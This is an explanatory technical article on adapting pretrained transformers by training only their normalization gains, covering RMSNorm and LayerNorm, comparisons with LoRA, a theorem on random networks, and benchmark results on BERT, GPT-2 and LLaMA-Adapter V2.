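# Training only the normalization gains of a pretrained transformer for instruction following and multimodal adaptation

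## What are normalization gains, and what does training only them involve?

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token of their input (a fragment of a word or a patch of an image) as a vector and pass these vectors through a stack of blocks with the same design. Each block contains two or more normalization layers, or norms, which bring a token's vector to a standard size and then multiply each of its coordinates by a learned number called a gain. A language model with 7 billion parameters has about a quarter of a million gains, or 0.004% of the total. Nearly all the other parameters are entries of large weight matrices.

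Gain training adapts a pretrained transformer to a new task by adjusting only its normalization gains. If the norms also add a learned bias to each coordinate, those biases are trained too. The weight matrices keep their values from pretraining on a large general body of text, and the new round of training is much shorter. Several groups of researchers report that models adapted this way can learn new tasks, new domains and even how to handle image input. It is sometimes hard to tell how much of these results is due to the gains, partly because papers use the same name for rather different set-ups.

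### Where the gains sit

Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, appears in many of the experiments and is a convenient example. Its 7-billion-parameter version has 32 blocks and works with vectors of 4,096 coordinates (Cancedda, 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*).

For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream begins as the token's entry in an embedding table, and every layer adds its output to it. A block proceeds in this order:

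1. A norm takes a copy of the stream, normalizes it and multiplies it by a gain vector.
2. The attention layer computes an output from this copy and from the matching copies for earlier tokens. The model adds the output to the original, unnormalized stream.
3. Another norm, with a gain vector of its own, treats a copy of the updated stream in the same way.
4. The feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately, computes its output from that copy, and the model adds this to the stream as well.

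For a stream h, the block therefore computes

h ← h + Attention(Norm₁(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm₂(h))

A final norm follows the last block and also has its own gain vector. The output head, a matrix, then converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

This arrangement is a pre-norm block, because it applies normalization before each layer and leaves the stream itself unnormalized. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning it normalized the stream after every addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for the change. At the start of training, post-norm produces large expected gradients near the output, so training needs a warm-up with small steps, while pre-norm gradients are well-behaved from the beginning. However, nothing in the pre-norm design limits the size of the stream, which can grow exponentially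 from layer to layer, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes. The final norm controls the magnitude of what reaches the output, according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021).

Most large language models are pre-norm (the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Some recent ones have more norms than Llama. Gemma 3, for example, also normalizes the queries and keys inside attention and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, 2026). The same paper distinguishes input norms, which feed directly into a linear map, from output norms, which do not.

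### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two formulas cover nearly all the models in question. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates, and with a small constant that practical implementations include, the i-th coordinate of the result is

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates and σ² is their variance. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors with d entries each.

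Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling does the useful work and that subtracting the mean is dispensable. Their RMSNorm drops the mean and, in the form that language models use, the bias:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((1/d) · Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε)

The denominator is the root mean square of the coordinates, which gives RMSNorm its name. In their tests, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the input of every attention and feed-forward layer, and *Llama 2* (2023) kept it.

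For example, the vector (3, −1, 1, 5) has a root mean square of 3, so RMSNorm with all gains at 1 returns (1, −0.33, 0.33, 1.67). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean (2), then divides by the standard deviation (about 2.24), giving (0.45, −1.34, −0.45, 1.34). Changing the fourth gain from 1 to 0.5 halves the fourth output coordinate and leaves the other three unchanged. Multiplying the whole input by ten changes neither result, apart from the negligible effect of ε.

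LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ less in practice than you would expect from their formulas. They coincide when the coordinates have mean zero, and Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that in many common architectures one can build the mean subtraction into earlier weight matrices and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing any prediction.

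The model computes the mean and variance, or the root mean square, separately for each token, but the gain vector is the same for all tokens and inputs. Each coordinate of the gain vector usually starts at 1 and changes during pretraining. Gain training starts from these pretrained values.

### How many gains there are

Llama-2-7B has two norms in each of its 32 blocks and one final norm. Each norm has a gain vector of 4,096 numbers, so the model has 65 gain vectors and 266,240 gains in total. The counts for the larger models are below.

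| Llama-2 model | Blocks | Width | Gain vectors | Gains | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 65 | 266,240 | 0.004% |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 81 | 414,720 | 0.003% |
| 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 161 | 1,318,912 | 0.002% |

The denominators for the first two percentages are 6.7 and 13.0 billion parameters, the totals that Touvron and colleagues report for first-generation Llama models of the same width and depth. The denominator for the third is the nominal 70 billion.

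The gains' share of the parameters shrinks as models get wider. In the 7B model, with width D, each block has four attention matrices of D² entries each and three feed-forward matrices of about 2.7D² each. That makes roughly 12D² matrix entries and 2D gains, a ratio of about 6D to 1, so doubling the width halves the share. Wang and colleagues trained a narrower Llama-style model in which 80,640 of the 1.03 billion parameters, or 0.008%, are gains.

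### Other terms the experiments use

Full fine-tuning updates all the parameters of the pretrained model, so every task needs its own complete copy. *LoRA* (2021) describes this as prohibitively expensive for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

That paper proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a trained product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W is k by d, then B is k by r and A is r by d, where the rank r is much smaller than k and d. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and that one can add BA into W after training so that the adapted model runs at its original speed. LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning but many more than gain training. At rank 1, on a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it trains 8,192 numbers, as many as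 both gain vectors of a Llama-2-7B block combined.

Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of instructions and good answers. It teaches a pretrained language model, which has learned only to continue text, to respond to requests. People can write the answers, or another model can help produce them.

A connector joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns a picture into a set of feature vectors, and the connector maps these into vectors the language model can take as input. The connector can be as simple as a single linear map, which *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2023) used between an image encoder and Llama-2 or Vicuna models.

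### The training procedure

The procedure differs from ordinary fine-tuning in one step. After loading the pretrained model, the experimenter freezes all parameters except those in the normalization layers. Training then proceeds as usual: the model predicts the answers in the training data, a loss function measures the error, and an optimizer adjusts the trainable parameters to reduce it.

The gradient for the i-th gain is the error signal at the norm's i-th output multiplied by the normalized i-th coordinate, summed over all tokens. Zhang and Sennrich point out that using the normalized value rather than the raw one keeps the updates stable when the input is large. This is useful in a pre-norm model, where the residual stream tends to grow with depth.

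The frozen matrices are still part of the computation. The error signal must travel back through every frozen layer above the first block to reach that block's gains. Freezing the matrices mostly saves memory, because they need neither gradients nor the running averages that common optimizers keep for each trainable number.

The method's biggest advantage seems to be storage. At two bytes per number, the 266,240 gains of Llama-2-7B take up about half a megabyte, while a copy of the whole model takes more than 13 gigabytes. A user can keep one copy of the pretrained model and a small file of gains for each task, and switch tasks by swapping the gains. The adapted model has the same layers as the original and runs at the same speed.

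Hugging Face's *LayerNorm Tuning* documents an implementation in PEFT, a widely used library for fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. Its example applies the method to Llama-2-7B in a few lines of code. By default, the implementation trains every norm in the model, and a separate option lets the user train and save other modules.

### Origins

The idea comes from image recognition and an older technique, batch normalization, which computes a mean and a variance for each feature across a batch of training examples. LayerNorm instead computes them across the coordinates of a single example. After training, a network with batch normalization stores averages of these statistics and uses them on new images. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which of two image collections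 a batch came from, using only the means and variances of one layer. They conjectured that the weight matrices store knowledge about labels and the normalization statistics store knowledge about the domain. Their method recomputed the statistics on the new images without changing anything else, including the gains and biases. On a standard test with three image domains, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%.

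Later papers on gain training cite this work as a precedent, but the similarity is limited. LayerNorm and RMSNorm store no statistics to recompute for a new domain, so only the gains and biases can be adapted, and Li and colleagues left those unchanged. A closer precedent is a 2019 method by Mudrakarta and colleagues, which kept one image network frozen and trained separate batch-normalization parameters for each task.

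In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze image networks at their random initial weights, so there were no learned features to draw on, and trained only the gains and biases. A 110-layer network with 8,300 trainable parameters, 0.48% of its total, reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark. Guessing gives 10%, and ordinary training of the same network gave 93.3%. An 866-layer network reached 82%. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere in that larger network gave 56%, so the position of the gains and biases matters as well as their number. Because the frozen weights were random, the results alone don't show how a pretrained network would respond.

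Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022) brought the method to language models as LN-tuning in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*. They observed that earlier lightweight methods had added parts to the attention or feed-forward layers and left the pretrained norms unchanged. They trained only the LayerNorm gains and biases of BERT and GPT-2, about 0.03% to 0.04% of the parameters. The results generally fell short of methods that trained ten times as many parameters.

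### What papers mean by "LayerNorm tuning"

The name no longer reliably indicates which parameters are trained. For a Llama model, it refers to RMSNorm, which has gains but no biases. That difference is harmless, but other parameters are often trained at the same time, which is a larger problem.

The configuration that Zhao and colleagues label "LayerNorm" also trains the connector, the word-embedding table and the output head. It trains 3.78% of the parameters at the 7B scale and 2.50% at 13B, and almost none of these are normalization gains. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so in the 7B model the embedding table and the output head together hold about 262 million parameters, nearly a thousand times as many as the gains. A second configuration, "LayerNorm-simp.", freezes these parts and trains only the gains, which make up 0.004% of the parameters at 7B and 0.003% at 13B. Like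 the first configuration, it relies on a connector already trained for three epochs on captioned images.

This distinction affects how to read the paper's best-known claim, an average improvement of over 20% compared with LoRA at the 13B scale, with 41.9% fewer trainable parameters. The claim concerns the broader configuration, because the 41.9% reduction is from the 4.30% of parameters that LoRA trains to 2.50%. Hugging Face repeats the claim in the documentation for software that trains only the norms by default.

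Classification tasks raise a similar issue on a smaller scale. A pretrained language model has no output layer for, say, sentiment labels, so the experimenter must add one with random weights and train it together with the gains. When Frankle and colleagues trained the output layer of their random networks along with the gains and biases, top-five accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, rose by about 25 percentage points. This measure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. Training only the output layer of their 200-layer network gave an accuracy of just 2.7%.

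## What can a changed gain do to the layers that read it?

In a pre-norm block, the normalized vector goes straight into one or more weight matrices, so the effect of a gain is easy to write down. Let n(x) be a token's vector after normalization but before the gains, and let W be a matrix that reads it. The layer computes

y = W diag(γ) n(x)

where diag(γ) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The k-th output is

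yₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ · γⱼ · nⱼ(x)

γⱼ multiplies every weight in column j of W. Raising γⱼ by 10% therefore has the same effect as raising every weight in column j by 10% in every matrix that takes the norm's output as input.

In Llama-2-7B, the norm before attention feeds the query, key and value matrices, so each of its gains rescales 12,288 weights. The norm before the feed-forward layer feeds the gate and up matrices, and each of its gains rescales about 22,000 weights. Including the final norm, which feeds the output head, the gains rescale roughly 70% of the model's weights. The other 30% are in the embedding table and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers.

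### A worked example

The vector x = (3, 1) has a root mean square of √5, or about 2.236, so normalizing it gives n = (1.342, 0.447). Let W have the rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), each of which produces the input to one neuron.

The output is (0.447, 1.118) with γ = (1, 1) and (−0.447, 1.565) with γ = (1, 2). Doubling the second gain makes the first neuron's input negative, with the sign changing as the gain passes 1.5. In a layer with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, that neuron would then output zero.

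The second column of W is (−2, 1), and the output moved by 0.447 times this column. The same gain change moves other tokens' outputs along the same line, by different amounts. For x = (3, −1), the second coordinate of n is −0.447, so the output moves in the opposite direction, from (2.236, 0.224) to (3.130, −0.224), and this time the second neuron changes sign.

### The gain update and the LoRA update

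If training moves the gains from γ to γ′, the equivalent change in the weights is

ΔW = W diag(γ′ − γ) = Σⱼ (γ′ⱼ − γⱼ) wⱼ eⱼᵀ

where wⱼ is column j of the pretrained matrix and eⱼ is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero update, and belongs to a single gain. Pretraining has already fixed both of its factors: the update takes coordinate j as input and pushes the output along wⱼ. Training chooses only how far, and whether forwards or backwards.

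The terms add up to a high-rank update. If the columns of W are linearly independent, the rank of ΔW equals the number of gains that changed, which can be all 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. But the update has only 4,096 free parameters, and the query, key and value matrices share them.

By contrast, the rank of LoRA's update, ΔW = BA, can't exceed r, which is often 16 or less, but training chooses both the input directions (the rows of A) and the output directions (the columns of B). For a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, count 130,816 independent dimensions of possible updates, slightly fewer than the 131,072 numbers that LoRA trains, because different pairs of B and A can give the same product.

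At ordinary ranks, neither method can reproduce every update the other can make. LoRA at rank 16 can reproduce the effect on one matrix of changing any 16 gains, but not of changing all 4,096 independently. Gain training can't reproduce even a typical rank-one LoRA update. In the example above, LoRA could change the weight −2 to −4 and leave the other three weights alone, which flips the first neuron for x = (3, 1) without affecting the second neuron for any token. No choice of the two gains can do this, because the gain that changes the −2 also changes the 1 below it.

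The high rank of a gain update is weak evidence of flexibility, which depends on how many different updates training can choose from. Rank counts only the independent directions in one finished update.

### Folding gains into the weights

Because a gain acts only through the next layer's weights W, it can be removed from the model. Multiplying each column of W by its gain and setting all the gains to 1 leaves every output unchanged. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) gives the one-line proof for RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, the normalization bias β also moves into the next layer's bias. If that layer computes W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, its new bias is Wβ + b.

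Researchers routinely fold normalization parameters into the weights. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, does this by default when it loads a model, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). After gain training, a user can fold in the new gains to get an ordinary set of weights, but loses the convenience of a half-megabyte file per task.

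Folding is exact only if the norm's output goes only into linear maps. Li, Yang and colleagues list where this holds: the input norms of pre-norm blocks, and a final norm in front of an output head that doesn't share its weights with the embedding table. It fails for norms on queries and keys, for the norms that Gemma models apply to the outputs of their layers, and for the residual path of post-norm models such as BERT. In BERT the normalized vector is itself the residual stream, so changing a gain alters both the next layer's input and what the residual connection carries past that layer. Column rescaling therefore doesn't fully describe gain training in BERT, which some of the early experiments used.

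Two models that differ only by folding compute the same function, but they can be different starting points for fine-tuning. LoRA is unaffected in terms of what it can reach. If W becomes W + BA, the folded matrix becomes W diag(γ) + B(A diag(γ)), and the second term still has rank at most r. But Li, Yang and colleagues show that folding does affect two other methods:

- PiSSA starts LoRA from the largest singular components of the pretrained matrix and freezes the remainder. Rescaling the columns changes those components, and with them the split between trained and frozen parts.
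- Block OFT multiplies the pretrained matrix by rotations that act on groups of input coordinates. Rotating and then rescaling by unequal gains generally gives a different result from rescaling and then rotating, so the set of matrices it can reach changes.

The paper is a technical report from October 2026, written with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. It has not gone through a journal or conference, but these claims are simple enough to check by hand.

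Gain training can reach the same functions before and after folding, as long as no pretrained gain is zero, but the same step can change the weights by a different percentage. In a folded model every gain starts at 1, so a step of 0.01 changes each column by 1%. In the original model, the same step changes a column by 10% if its gain is 0.1 and by 0.5% if its gain is 2.

The functions that gain training can reach depend on the residual stream's coordinate system. Once the gains are folded into the weights, we can rotate that coordinate system and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the model's function, because RMSNorm without gains commutes with rotations (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, 2026). Gain training on the rotated model would stretch the stream along different axes and generally reach a different set of functions,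 whereas LoRA would reach the same set as before. Gain training therefore seems likely to work best where the coordinates that pretraining produced happen to be useful for the new task.

### Scaling all the gains of one norm

We can see how gains act beyond the first matrix by multiplying every gain in one norm by the same factor c. Training would change the gains unevenly, but the effects of a uniform change are easier to work out. We use a Llama-style block, which has no biases and no norms on its queries or keys.

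In the attention layer, queries, keys and values are all multiplied by c. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it is multiplied by c². The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and scaling the scores up concentrates these weights. If a token attends to two earlier tokens with scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the weight. With c = 1.1, the scores become 3.63 and 1.21, and the first token gets 92%. The values that the layer averages are also 10% larger, so both the mixture and the size of the attention output change. At c = 0 the layer adds nothing to the stream, so gain training could in principle turn a whole layer off.

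The gated feed-forward layer is less regular. Wang and colleagues write its output as

W_down ( σ(W_gate(γ ⊙ n)) ⊙ W_up(γ ⊙ n) )

where σ is an activation function. Let g be the gate input of one hidden unit and u its up input. The factor c turns σ(g) · u into σ(cg) · cu. Llama's activation function is SiLU, σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Units with a strongly positive gate input therefore grow by about c², while units with a strongly negative one shrink. The mixture of active units changes, so the output can point in a new direction.

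At the final norm, c multiplies every score that the output head assigns to the vocabulary, so it acts as an inverse temperature. The model's predictions become more confident when c is above 1 and less confident when it is below 1. The order of the candidate tokens stays the same, so changing c at this norm alone would not affect the output of greedy decoding, which always picks the top token.

| Norm scaled by c | Quantity | Factor | Change at c = 1.1 |
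|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | Attention scores | c² | +21% |
| Before attention | Values | c | +10% |
| Before feed-forward | Hidden unit with gate input 1 | depends on gate input | +24% |
| Before feed-forward | Hidden unit with gate input −4 | depends on gate input | −18% |
| Final | Output scores | c | +10% |

The next norm divides by the size of the residual stream, so a larger attention output affects later layers mainly by making up a larger share of that stream.

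Extra norms can cancel these effects. In Gemma 3, scaling all the gains before attention by a factor c doesn't change the attention scores, because the norms on queries and keys divide out c. The values still scale by c, but the norm on the attention layer's output removes that factor. Apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε, only changes to the gains' relative sizes matter, so results from a Llama model may not carry over to such an architecture.

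### What gains can't do

A gain has the same value for every token. This hardly restricts what the layer can do with a single token. If no coordinate of n is zero, the gains can turn n into any vector, so the layer can produce any output that its matrix allows. In the worked example, γ = (0.667, 1.5) gives the output (−0.447, 1.118) for x = (3, 1), which flips the first neuron and leaves the second unchanged. But the same gains also affect other tokens, and for x = (3, −1) they flip the second neuron, from 0.224 to −0.224. Only the division by the vector's size adapts to the token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies that size as the only part of LayerNorm that folding can't remove.

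The matrices behind a norm also have to share its gains. Making a coordinate more important for queries makes it equally more important for keys and values. Leaving aside the position encoding and a constant, the attention score between tokens s and t is

n(s)ᵀ diag(γ) W_Qᵀ W_K diag(γ) n(t)

Each entry of the product W_QᵀW_K determines how strongly one coordinate of a token interacts with one coordinate of another token. Gains multiply the entry for coordinates a and b by γₐγ_b, so doubling γₐ doubles the interaction of coordinate a with every other coordinate and quadruples its interaction with itself. Gains therefore can't strengthen one pairing without changing others.

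Wang and colleagues treat this sharing as a weakness in pretraining and propose separate gain vectors for the query, key and value matrices. When the weights are trainable, separate gains affect only the course of training, because the weights could absorb them. If the weights were frozen, separate gains would triple the number of trainable gain values at each attention norm.

Gains also can't mix coordinates. They can strengthen, weaken, delete or reverse a coordinate, but they can't add some of coordinate 5 to coordinate 9. A weight of zero stays zero whatever the gains. Since the new matrix's columns are rescaled versions of the old ones, its outputs can't leave the space that the old columns span. This doesn't limit a square matrix of full rank, but it does limit the gate and up matrices, which turn 4,096 coordinates into about 11,000. Their outputs occupy at most a 4,096-dimensional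 subspace. LoRA can push outputs outside that subspace.

Finally, gains in Llama don't directly scale the inputs to the attention-output matrix or to W_down, the matrix at the end of the feed-forward layer, because neither matrix takes its input from a norm. Gains can change those inputs indirectly, but every contribution to the stream is still a combination of the same pretrained columns. By contrast, (IA)³, a method from 2022, trains a scale vector directly in front of W_down and others on the keys and values. Gemma's output norms also have gains, which rescale each coordinate of a layer's contribution just before the model adds it to the stream.

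### A theorem about random networks

Despite these restrictions, a random network can exactly reproduce any given target network if only its normalization gains and biases are set correctly. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) proved this well-known theoretical result in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*. They wanted to explain why networks with random frozen weights had done so well in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues.

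The target is a fully connected ReLU network with l layers of width d. The random network has 2l layers, whose widths alternate between d² and d. With probability 1 over the random weights, some choice of gains and biases makes the random network match the target's output on every input vector of norm at most 1.

The proof replaces each layer of the target with two layers of the random network. Let W₁ and W₂ be the random matrices of those two layers, Γ₁ the diagonal matrix of gains between them, and W* the matrix of the target layer.

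1. Make the biases of the first random layer so large that every ReLU receives a positive input. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so this layer is now linear.
2. Choose the biases of the second layer to cancel the constant that the first ones introduced. The pair of layers now computes W₂Γ₁W₁x.
3. Solve W₂Γ₁W₁ = W* for the gains. This is a system of d² linear equations, one for each entry of W*, with d² unknown gains. For random matrices it has exactly one solution with probability 1.

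Step 3 resembles the gain update in a transformer. The product W₂Γ₁W₁ is a sum of fixed rank-one matrices, each built from a column of W₂ and a row of W₁ and weighted by a gain. A weighted sum of d² random rank-one matrices can equal any d-by-d matrix. A transformer's norm has only d such matrices for each weight matrix that follows it, so changing its gains can produce only a d-dimensional subspace of the possible updates.

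The theorem thus relies on a very large number of gains. For d = 4,096, it would need about 16.8 million per target layer, whereas all of Llama-2-7B has 266,240. The random network has about as many trainable gains as the target has weights, and about d times as many parameters in total. Giannou and colleagues also prove variants that trade width for depth using skip connections, or that set most of the random weights to zero. If the target's matrices have rank r, a width of dr is enough instead of d². The number of gains in these constructions still scales roughly with the number of free parameters in the target, so the theorem can't explain how a tiny number of gains could be enough.

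The theorem doesn't apply to transformers. Its networks have no attention, and their gains come after a linear map and before the ReLU, while a pre-norm transformer applies its gains before the linear map. The proof treats the mean and variance as constants, which fits a trained network with batch normalization but not LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Step 1 of the proof also depends on biases, which RMSNorm usually lacks.

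The theorem also does not cover training. It shows that suitable gains exist, and the proof finds them by solving equations that use the target's known weights. Someone who fine-tunes a model has only examples and gradients, and Giannou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to gradient-based training. They leave open the case of a network already trained on a related task and the extension to transformers.

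### Are gains redundant or expressive?

Wang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that gains add no expressive power in pre-norm architectures. They rely on the folding identity, which says that a model without gains can use the matrix W diag(γ) to compute whatever a model with the matrix W and gains γ computes. They find that gains still help pretraining, which they attribute to faster optimization.

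Wang and colleagues let the weights take any value, so the gains can only duplicate something the weights could already do. Giannou and colleagues instead freeze the weights, which leaves the gains as the only way to change the function. Gain training also freezes the weights, but it has far fewer gains than their theorem requires.

Unfreezing the input-norm gains during full fine-tuning therefore doesn't enlarge the set of functions a Llama-style model can represent. Training them alongside LoRA does, because a low-rank update to a frozen matrix generally can't reproduce the effect of rescaling thousands of its columns.

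## Can gain training teach a text model new tasks and instruction following?

On tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence, models in which only the normalization layers are trained score a few points below fully fine-tuned models. The effect of gain training on instruction following is harder to judge because the experiments usually train other parameters too.

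### Language-understanding tasks

The early experiments mostly used BERT, a 2018 model that produces a vector for each token of a text but doesn't generate answers. Training its norms for a task therefore also requires training a new output layer.

Qi and colleagues tested LN-tuning on eight datasets covering named-entity recognition, inference between sentences, paraphrase, sentiment and multiple-choice questions. They compared it with full fine-tuning and several methods that train few parameters. Adapters add small trained layers beside the feed-forward layers. Prefix-tuning gives each attention layer trained keys and values, as if extra tokens came before the text. The MAM adapter combines these two methods, and BitFit trains biases already in the model. The table shows average scores across all eight datasets.

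| Method | Share trained, BERT-large | BERT-large | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.9 | 76.3 |
| MAM adapter | 0.66% | 79.0 | 76.7 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.33% | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| Adapter | 0.33% | 78.2 | 75.5 |
| LN-tuning | 0.03% | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| BitFit | 0.07% | 74.8 | 72.2 |

Three datasets account for most of the gap between LN-tuning and full fine-tuning on BERT-large. LN-tuning scored 59.6 against 69.8 on CommonsenseQA, 70.5 against 80.4 on CB (an inference dataset with 250 examples) and 78.9 against 85.2 on one of the two entity-recognition sets. Of the other five, it was slightly ahead on one and at most 3 points behind on the rest.

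The comparison may not have been fair to full fine-tuning. On BERT-base it scored 50.2 on CommonsenseQA, 8 points below LN-tuning and 10 below the adapters. Qi and colleagues list learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0002 for the methods other than LN-tuning. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, used at most 0.00005 when they fully fine-tuned BERT-large. Rates that are too high can damage pretrained weights, so a better-tuned baseline might have widened the gap.

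The scores also vary between runs. In a later table of the same paper, LN-tuning averages 77.0 on BERT-large instead of 76.1, and its score on one BERT-base dataset is 81.0 instead of 74.0. A difference of about a point between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

That later table also separates the gains from the biases, which matters for Llama-style models because their norms have no biases:

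| Trained parameters | BERT-large | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and biases | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| Biases only | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Gains only | 71.3 | 68.7 |

How much leaving out the biases lowers scores depends on the task. For sentiment on BERT-large, training gains alone did almost as well as training gains and biases together (91.6 against 91.9). On one entity-recognition dataset, the score fell from 80.2 with both to 69.5 with gains alone. The usual LN-tuning scores for BERT may therefore overstate what gains can do alone. However, BERT is post-norm, and the comparison with Llama is loose in any case.

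Qi and colleagues also trained the 24-block version of GPT-2, which, like Llama, is a pre-norm model that generates text. They tested it on turning tables of data into sentences and on summarizing chat conversations. LN-tuning again scored slightly below full fine-tuning, with 64.1 BLEU against 65.1 on one table-to-text set and 39.5 ROUGE-L against 41.6 on the summaries (both measures count overlaps with a human-written reference). BitFit scored 36.2 on the summaries. All methods used a learning rate of 0.0002, but the BERT experiments had suggested that LN-tuning sometimes needs a higher one, so these results may understate how well it can do.

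### Combining norm training with other methods

Norm training can also be combined with other methods, and Qi and colleagues added it to several of them on BERT-large. The average score rose from 78.3 to 79.8 with prefix-tuning, from 74.0 to 76.0 with adapters after the attention layer, and from 74.8 to 76.8 with BitFit. It fell slightly with two kinds of feed-forward adapter, from 78.2 to 77.8 and from 76.2 to 76.0, and stayed at 79.0 with the MAM adapter.

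They conclude that norm training helps methods that work on attention and harms those that work on the feed-forward layers. The evidence for harm is weak, since the drops of 0.2 and 0.4 are smaller than the difference between the two LN-tuning averages above. The benefit for prefix-tuning is also uncertain, because more than half of it comes from the small CB dataset, and on BERT-base the same combination improved the average by only 0.2, from 76.6 to 76.8.

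### BERT-large on GLUE

ValizadehAslani and Liang trained even fewer parameters and tested on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Their norm-only version trained 51,202 of the model's 333,581,314 parameters, compared with 274,434 for BitFit.

The last number, 51,202, is exactly the parameter count of one norm per block plus an output layer for two classes. BERT-large has 24 blocks and a width of 1,024, so the gains and biases of one norm per block total 49,152 parameters, and the output layer adds 2,050. The experiment thus trained only the norm after each feed-forward layer and left the norm after attention frozen. About 24,600 of the trained parameters were gains.

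These are GLUE test scores, multiplied by 100. GLUE uses different measures for different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | What the model judges | Full | BitFit | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.9 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| MNLI, mismatched | The same, for other kinds of text | 84.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| RTE | The same, with little training data | 70.6 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
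| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 91.7 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| QQP | Are two questions equivalent? | 69.6 | 68.7 | 66.9 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 87.2 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 91.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 59.0 | 55.9 | 54.2 |

Norm training came within 3 points of full fine-tuning on every task except CoLA, where it was almost 5 points lower. It scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on sentiment.

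ValizadehAslani and Liang report no statistically significant difference between norm training and BitFit (P = 0.55 for validation and test scores combined). But their test does not pair scores by task, so the large differences between tasks hide the small ones between methods. BitFit scored 0.2 to 1.8 points higher in eight of the nine rows of test-set results. It therefore seems slightly better, but it trained five times as many parameters.

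This reverses the order that Qi and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the two papers counted different parameters as part of BitFit. ValizadehAslani and Liang's total includes the biases of the norms, whereas Qi and colleagues' percentages are consistent only with a version of BitFit that leaves those biases out.

Both studies show that a pretrained BERT needs very little adjustment to become a decent classifier. It is less clear how much the norms contribute, because neither study reports a run that trained only the new output layer. As the closest control, ValizadehAslani and Liang trained an equal number of randomly chosen parameters and got lower scores on every test set.

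### LLaMA-Adapter V2

Choosing between a few labels is a much narrower task than answering arbitrary requests. *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (Gao, Han et al., 2023) was an early attempt to teach Llama the broader task with little compute, and it trained the norms along with other parameters.

Their earlier system, LLaMA-Adapter, froze Llama and gave its upper layers a set of trained vectors known as adaptation prompts, which the attention layers treat as extra tokens. A gate that starts at zero controls the influence of the prompts, so the model initially behaves as it did before. Gao and colleagues thought this too restrictive, since nothing inside the language model itself could change. Version 2 keeps the prompts and gates, unfreezes all the norms and adds a bias b and a scale s to every linear layer:

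y = s · (Wx + b)

The biases start at 0 and the scales at 1, so they too leave the model unchanged at first.

The system also accepts images, and two kinds of data train separate sets of parameters:

- 52,000 instructions, with answers written by GPT-4, train the norms, the new biases and scales, and the late adaptation prompts with their gates.
- 567,000 image-caption pairs train the layers that project image features into the model and the gated attention near its input.

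The captions outnumber the instructions by about ten to one. Gao and colleagues found that letting both kinds of data update the same parameters could badly damage the model's ability to follow instructions, so they had each kind update different parameters.

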